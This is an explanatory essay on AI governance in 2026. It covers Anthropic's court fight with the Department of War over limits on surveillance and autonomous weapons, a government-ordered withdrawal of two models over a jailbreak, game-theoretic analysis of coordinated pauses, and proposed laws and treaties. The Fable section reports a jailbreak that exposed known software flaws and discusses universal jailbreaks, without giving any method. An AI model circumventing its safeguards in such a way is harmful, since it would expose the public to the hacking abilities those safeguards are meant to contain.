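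Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who argued that a good strategy for slowing down "cannot be improvised during a crisis". She also warned that "pacing buys time, not safety", since a pause helps only if people use it to fix something.

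Amodei described the November measures as steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". He also wrote that the company would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but he did not specify what evidence would change its mind. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current. That version does not mention a 14-day wait, so the company could end the experiment without violating the policy.

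## What happened when a government opposed a company's red lines?

In the week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it kept two other red lines, which limited what the US military could do with Claude, despite much more direct pressure. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from all federal work, and the two sides were still in court in late 2026.

### Two prohibitions and a deadline

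US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also made a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. According to Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the department had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

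In autumn 2025 the department asked for new terms that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

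Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He thought mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values even where it was legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" one day, but that today's models make too many mistakes, and he offered to help with research to improve them.

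The surveillance limit was therefore a flat ban. The weapons limit was closer to a conditional red line, but Amodei did not specify how reliable a model would have to be or who would test it. An official who agreed with him about today's models still couldn't tell when Anthropic would change its terms.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and some other agencies up to six months to comply. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The department's written justification, a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, is dated three days later. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

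### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

The government argues that elected leaders and the law should decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Michael also had a practical worry. He said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which would work poorly in the middle of a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that commanders can't be sure what they will be able to do if the company keeps control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on.

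Amodei agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, and replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the two limits concerned broad kinds of use, not particular operations. An Anthropic executive had once questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to another contractor, but Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object. He had also offered to help the department switch suppliers. Once the department had installed Claude, Anthropic could not see the military's requests, change the model or shut it down.

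The government's argument is a good reason to buy from another company, since commanders need to know what their software will do and voters can't remove Anthropic's executives. But it doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude to write its advertisements, as Hegseth's order implied. Amodei also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

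Amodei's argument about surveillance is strongest where the law has fallen behind the technology. Congress has far more authority than a company to set limits, but until it updates the law, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few limits in place.

### What OpenAI accepted

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI (2026) claimed that the agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company. OpenAI also had red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted the general permission that Anthropic had refused. The table compares Anthropic's existing terms with those in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*.

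| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses that its policy allows, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans (added within days) |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
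| Means of checking | None once the model is installed | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud, with its own classifiers |

OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker because it depends partly on the department's own policy, which the department can rewrite. In a memo to his staff that leaked on 4 March, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" and said some of the public claims about them were lies. He apologised the next day for the memo's tone. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Mowshowitz called "all lawful use" highly unusual language for such a contract.

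The surveillance wording that OpenAI added covers personal data bought from companies, which was Amodei's main example. That removed much of the difference between the two contracts, although the word "intentional" could still allow surveillance that officials describe as accidental.

OpenAI's terms may be easier to enforce because the company says it can check whether the department is obeying them. Anthropic's prohibitions were firmer, but it had to trust the department to comply. If OpenAI's classifiers can block a request, OpenAI has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. This makes it harder to believe that the department punished Anthropic mainly because it feared interruptions. But outsiders can't see how the classifiers work or what OpenAI would do if they detected a forbidden use.

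Google and OpenAI employees had meanwhile signed an open letter on these limits, "We Will Not Be Divided". They argued that the department was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, which works only if nobody knows where the others stand. They asked their leaders to refuse together. The letter showed the employees' position but could not bind their employers, and OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording. In March, employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

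### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that most of them were illegal. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public, and that they had no real evidence that it would sabotage anything. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

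The federal appeals court in Washington, however, declined in April to suspend the second designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation.

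The majority also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case, which Lin also examined, Anthropic worked with the Centers for Disease Control to fix the problem. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, so the case is weak evidence about a version made for the military.

The law in the California case concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person", so the second applies more easily to an American company that is merely stubborn. But the judges also disagreed about why the government had acted.

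On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided. The legal site Lawfare predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018 (Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

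Other parts of the government had kept working with Anthropic. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed how they might collaborate on Mythos, the company's new model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it. But by 10 September the department itself had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), and it expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

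### The price and the gain

Anthropic lost the department's business because of the refusal, including an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Amodei wrote that the company had already given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

The government's retaliation could have cost Anthropic far more. Anthropic told the California court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its overall 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. Lin's order in March prevented much of this harm, and the company's valuation rose. The actual loss was probably much smaller than Anthropic had feared, though nobody has published a full account.

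When Amodei refused on 26 February, he could not have known that a judge would step in, and giving in looked much less harmful to the company, at least in the short run. Keeping a promise under those conditions is good evidence of conviction, or of a fear that staff and customers would leave if the company broke it.

Anthropic's gains are harder to measure. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and the department could buy from them instead. Nobody has shown publicly that the department planned mass surveillance of Americans, so we can't tell how much the refusal prevented. The clearest effects were indirect. The public learned what the department was asking for, and OpenAI tightened its wording within days.

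The dispute may also have discouraged other companies from setting public red lines. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. After Anthropic's year in court, a supplier might decide to have no red lines on military use, or to keep them private.

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in the same week, but it kept these limits, partly because it could not have dropped them quietly. They were short and public, and the company had written them into its terms long before the dispute. Anyone could see, without testing a model, that accepting "all lawful uses" would abandon them. The promise to pause left the company more room to argue that circumstances had changed, and keeping that promise could have hurt the company more than keeping the limits.

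The dispute tested only whether Anthropic would delete its prohibitions under pressure, not whether it would notice a customer ignoring them. Anthropic had no way to detect violations on the military's own systems.

### The withdrawal of Fable

The government stopped two of Anthropic's models without first publishing any condition for doing so. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company had to switch both models off for every customer.

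The government did not explain its concern in the directive, but Anthropic understood it to be about a way to jailbreak Fable, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the method uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. By 30 June the government had agreed to let the models return, and Anthropic planned to restore access on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). A source at Anthropic told Axios that talks with the government had resolved the concerns (The Jerusalem Post, *Following two-week US government ban, Anthropic's Fable 5 to come back online*).

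Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in downplaying the danger. Officials may have known something they could not publish. Acting without a written rule let them move quickly, which would have mattered if the flaw had been serious.

A published condition could have specified how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a ban, whether it matters that rival models can do the same thing, and what repair would end the ban. One possible condition is the discovery of a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding one. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks, so if any jailbreak were enough for a ban, the government might have to withdraw every frontier model. Without a stated condition, other companies could not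 tell which faults in their own models would lead to the same order.

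## Can rival companies, governments and researchers commit together?

When Anthropic refused the military's terms, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. A supplier that refuses alone may therefore change little except who gets the contract. A developer that pauses alone has a similar problem, because its rivals can keep developing.

### The pause game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. The numbers, invented for illustration, show how much each developer values the result, with A's value first.

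| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rival companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the leading AI companies in the summer of 2026.

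Now suppose a developer must pay a penalty, F, if it races while the other pauses. Racing against a paused developer is then worth 4 − F. If F is greater than 1, this is less than the 3 each developer gets from a joint pause, so neither gains by breaking the pause and it is stable.

The penalty works only if somebody notices the racing. If inspectors catch it with probability q, the expected penalty is qF, which must exceed 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if inspectors catch more than half of violations. If they catch one in five, the penalty has to be above 5.

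Even a large penalty leaves a second stable outcome, in which both sides race because each expects the other to. The game has become a stag hunt, like Carlsmith's example of two countries rushing to build superintelligence. If A thinks B will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 3p to A, and racing is worth (4 − qF)p + (1 − p). Pausing is better when

p > 1/(qF)

A must be more than 80 per cent sure that B will pause if the expected penalty for cheating is 1.25, but 25 per cent is enough if the penalty is 4. Rivals who distrust each other can therefore still pause together, provided that cheating is easy to detect and heavily penalised.

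### The end-of-2026 deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments for an agreement with real enforcement by the end of 2026, but did not propose a treaty text. Its organisers left the choice of red lines to talks between scientists and diplomats and gave only examples, such as bans on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, on AI systems that pretend to be human, and on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

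The organisers argued that such an agreement is feasible because even rival states want to avoid disasters that cross borders. They probably do, but in the pause game both sides also prefer a joint pause, and they race anyway. The campaign cites as a precedent a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, adopted by all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. But the recommendation isn't binding, so a government that ignores it faces no penalty.

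The UN has mostly created forums for discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and neither body deals with military uses. Although neither can set a red line, both could help governments agree on the facts behind one.

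A separate series of AI summits came closer to a joint commitment. In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union said they would work out shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris declaration of February 2025 contained no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

With less than four weeks left, governments will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline. In late November Guterres was still asking countries to develop a framework within a year, and the talks on autonomous weapons had just ended with more talks planned. The new hotline between Washington and Beijing does not limit what either government may build.

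A narrower agreement may be easier to reach. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranked several possible deals between the United States and its adversaries in September. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest would be a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. He compared this limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side able to deter the other.

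A ban on helping terrorists make a virus would be the easiest deal on this list to reach, but it would also do the least to slow a race. Neither government gains much by giving such help, so the ban would hardly need a penalty. A speed limit on AI development would be harder to agree on because it would restrain the activity that might give a cheater a decisive lead, and inspectors would have to look for that activity inside data centres that also do ordinary work.

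### What became of the Seoul pledges

The 16 companies that made pledges in Seoul, later joined by four more, were supposed to publish their thresholds for intolerable risk by the Paris summit. At least twelve companies, including Anthropic, now have such policies. Others missed the deadline, and nobody had the power to penalise them. Each company also chose its own thresholds, so "intolerable" could mean something different at each.

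The promise not to develop or deploy a model if a company cannot keep its risks below a set threshold has fared worse. Anthropic's current policy does not commit the company to a delay if a close rival cannot show that the rival's models are safe. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These exceptions make sense in the pause game because they protect a company from getting 0 while its rival gets 4. But the Seoul pledge had no such exception. If every company claims one, a single careless developer could free all the others from their promises.

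The part about publishing has become law in some places. A California act in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes it harder to break a promise secretly. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, a trivial amount for a company that has just raised $81 billion. A developer can still withdraw a promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

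### What the companies propose

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, employees of rival companies wrote that competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone. The letter now has 1,386 signatures. It asks the US government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI research, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now or specify what evidence should lead to a slowdown.

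This omission made it easier to sign. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, as saying that they "don't want a pause" but want the option of one. Nolan also reported experts' view that the companies want neutral, government-backed verification that any slowdown is really happening, which in the terms of the game means asking the government to raise q.

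John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave another reason for signing. He hoped the letter would help establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows coordination is needed and knows that the others know it too. This could raise p, since a company is more likely to pause if it believes its rivals are also worried. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. But Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that Musk's company SpaceX was conspicuously absent, and even one frontier developer that races can undo a pause.

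Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, accused the letter of playing down the danger. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was as ambiguous as possible, but thought this was right because it let people with different fears sign the same request. The ambiguity may cause problems later, when the signatories have to decide whether it is time to slow down.

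Amodei's November essay goes much further. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports the five principles it proposes. The first is that companies should assess a frontier model's risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose any serious incidents. The second would require tests by the government or licensed outsiders and let the government block unacceptably dangerous models. The third would put independent evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee. The fourth is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones. The fifth would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

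The waiting period comes closest to a usable red line. It specifies the forbidden activity and the length of the wait, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. But it applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company might avoid it by making ten small improvements instead of one large one. Lifland and colleagues generously assumed it would apply to every improvement, however small, when they estimated its effect.

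Amodei wants a law because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Even if six companies each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping a voluntary promise, and their decisions are independent, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least one will break it.

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. Before passing each one, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. They suggested perplexity as a common measure and wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what AI models do. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did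 not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both think that cautious developers need protection from less cautious ones, and that safeguards should be ready before capabilities advance further. Altman also called Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would adopt it.

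Both proposals include capability thresholds that a company may pass only with adequate safeguards. Lifland quotes Amodei as favouring "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. The main difference is that Amodei would also limit speed, whereas Altman and Brockman did not specify how fast companies may move from one limit to the next. A threshold protects people only if somebody can tell whether the safeguards are adequate, but a waiting period can help even without that knowledge because it gives researchers time to find problems that the tests missed.

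They also differ on enforcement. Altman has welcomed a federal framework, but his November proposal begins with an agreement among companies, while Amodei's begins with legislation. An agreement could start sooner, but it might break competition law because rivals would be promising each other to hold back their products. Altman said publicly in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That claim is easier to defend for sharing safety methods than for jointly delaying products.

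Neither company can penalize the other. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's comparison between METR's evaluators and banking regulators, because banks listen to their regulators only under threat of serious government penalties. Embedded evaluators raise the chance of discovering a violation, q, but if the penalty, F, is zero, the expected penalty, qF, is also zero.

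### Three bills and their triggers

Three proposals from members of Congress could provide the penalty. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The table shows what would lead to a block and who could order it.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who may act |
|---|---|---|
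| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A judgement that a model is dangerous, with no binding federal safety standard | The government, advised by independent verifiers |
| MONITOR Act | Any planned release of an advanced model | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A model that seems unacceptably dangerous, or growth in capability beyond a set bound | The Commerce Secretary; a federal AI standards centre sets the bounds |

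The FRONTIER Act therefore has the weakest trigger. Without a binding standard, a company would struggle to predict a block, and officials would struggle to justify one. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the original version, introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte, was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version, led by the Democrat Lori Trahan, leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally backed it.

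Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, has the clearest trigger, because everybody can tell when a company wants to release a model. It also blocks a doubtful model unless an official approves it, whereas the other proposals require an official to intervene to stop one. But a release licence does little about a model that a company uses only internally, and internal use is how AI would automate AI research.

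The SAFE AI Act also covers internal use and would place government evaluators inside the companies. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of progress. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources they put into frontier models. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

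The draft bill lets officials write a red line but doesn't contain one. Officials can therefore adapt the bounds as measurement improves, but a future administration could set them so high that they never matter. The closest thing to a fixed trigger is the emergency power, which the bill's sponsors would reserve for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That power would take effect almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, the length of tasks that AI can complete will grow about 23-fold if it doubles every four months, or 512-fold if it doubles every two. Officials might have to rely on the emergency power when ordinary limits would be most useful.

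None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expected President Trump to veto any regulation of AI. Another thought that Republicans might cooperate after seeing the results of inaction. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Their audits could improve detection before Congress agrees on a penalty.

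Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agreed with both points but considered liability too weak an incentive on its own. Courts can order compensation after a cyberattack but not after human extinction.

### Plan A and its fallback

An American law can bind every developer in the United States and still leave China free to race. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is meant to cover both countries. The group defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country or worldwide build AI above a specified capability level.

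Lifland would have the United States pause first and then negotiate Plan A, which would ban runaway automated research and require mutual inspections. He would also consider a different treaty, Plan S, which would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research while keeping today's safe applications available. Those limits would stay until researchers knew with high confidence how to build superintelligence safely. If the talks failed, the United States would turn to Plan B, resuming AI development slowly while trying to slow China down too.

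Lifland would start without waiting for a tripwire, because he thinks the evidence already justifies a pause. The treaty can begin only when both governments accept it. In the scenario the group published in July, they accept it before the United States has any serious domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* later suggested that it might be good to begin with domestic regulation, which would give American inspectors some practice and Beijing something to observe.

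By pausing first, the United States would get the worst outcome in the pause game, at least for a while. If the game's payoffs are monthly, pausing alone for three months leaves it 3 units worse off than racing. A joint pause is worth 2 units a month more than a race, or 48 over two years. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a two-year deal by more than about 6 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the risk that the United States would fall behind for good, which could make the loss much larger. A short pause with a fixed review date would limit that risk.

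The condition for switching to Plan B is much vaguer. Lifland would switch only if negotiation failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed "determined to race to superintelligence come what may". Somebody who wants to resume could claim this condition was met after the first angry statement from Beijing, while opponents could always ask for another month of talks. The American government could instead announce that it will resume if China has not let inspectors into a list of large data centres within, say, nine months. China might use those months to catch up, so the government would also need a condition for ending the pause early.

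### Researchers who stop together

The people who build frontier AI could act without waiting for their employers or Congress. A researcher who stops work alone loses a salary and probably changes nothing. With a conditional pledge, each person promises to stop only if at least N colleagues do the same. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret until enough people had signed, so that nobody would risk punishment if too few did.

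Such a pledge can succeed where separate decisions fail. Suppose one of 100 researchers would stop alone, another would stop if one person already had, a third if two had, and so on up to the last, who would need 99. The first person's decision leads to the second's, and eventually everyone stops. But if the second person instead needs two others to stop first, only the first person stops. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used a similar example in 1978 to explain why two almost identical crowds can behave very differently.

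A pledge with a target of 50 people solves the problem. Fifty of the researchers are willing to stop if 49 others do, so all of them can safely sign. Once they stop together, the person who needed 50 others joins them, then the person who needed 51, and so on until all 100 have stopped.

AI workers have acted together before. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors who had dismissed Altman resigned. Altman returned within days. But Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, and many of them owned shares that would have lost value if the company collapsed. Researchers who stopped work over safety would have no such offer and would lower the value of their own shares. Foreign staff who lost their jobs could also lose their right to stay in the United States, since holders of the usual skilled-worker visa have about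 60 days to find another employer.

Some signatories would therefore probably change their minds. The Free State Project, a libertarian group, asked people to pledge to move to New Hampshire within five years of 20,000 people signing. It reached that target in 2016, but only about 6,200 had moved by 2022. If 50 researchers kept their word at the same rate, about 15 would stop, and most of those would soon see that too few colleagues had joined them.

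Where the signatories work also matters. On the evening the July letter appeared, one observer counted 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, including DeepMind. If those people had signed a pledge to stop work once 500 colleagues at any company agreed, Anthropic's staff could have met the target alone and given their rivals the lead. A separate target for each company would prevent this, but then the most reluctant workforce would decide the outcome. For example, a target of 300 at each company would have failed at Google. These figures also overstate the support for a pledge, because signing a letter is much easier than stopping work.

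Even a pledge that worked as planned could have bad effects. The people most willing to stop are probably those who worry most about safety, so their absence might leave a company less careful. The observer estimated from the signature counts and LinkedIn staff numbers that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3 per cent of OpenAI's. If all the signatories had stopped work, the company with the larger share of worried staff would have slowed down more.

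Automation also weakens such a pledge. OpenAI reported in September that its agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If a tenth of its staff had stopped work and the agents had carried on, the company would have lost only about 2.4 per cent of its combined workdays. The real loss would probably be larger, because people still make the most important decisions. But a pledge that could halt a company's research in 2026 might barely slow it a few years later, so organisers have a reason to start early.

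### Personal red lines

Some people in AI safety make the more modest proposal that employees should publish which events would make them resign. A researcher who writes this down before a crisis will find it harder to get used to each new danger, and colleagues can ask about it when one of those events occurs. If several people publish similar limits, they may also find they could act together.

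A resignation can attract attention even without a prior statement. Several heads of AI companies called for slower development soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning in September 2026, although the summer's incidents and Amodei's essay also influenced the debate. But managers cannot learn from one departure how many others would follow if the company went further.

The main objection is that such statements would become a formality. If companies or colleagues expected everyone to write one, most people would probably choose something safe, such as "I would resign if we acted recklessly." They could then stay through almost anything, because they would decide for themselves what was reckless. The statements might even reassure the public that employees were watching the company when few of them intended to leave.

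A better statement would name an event that other people can see. For example, a researcher could promise to resign within 30 days if the company released a model that exceeded one of the company's own thresholds without the safeguards its policy requires. Keeping the practice voluntary would help, because people with nothing definite to promise would have no reason to invent something. But managers who read these statements would learn how far they could go before anyone left.
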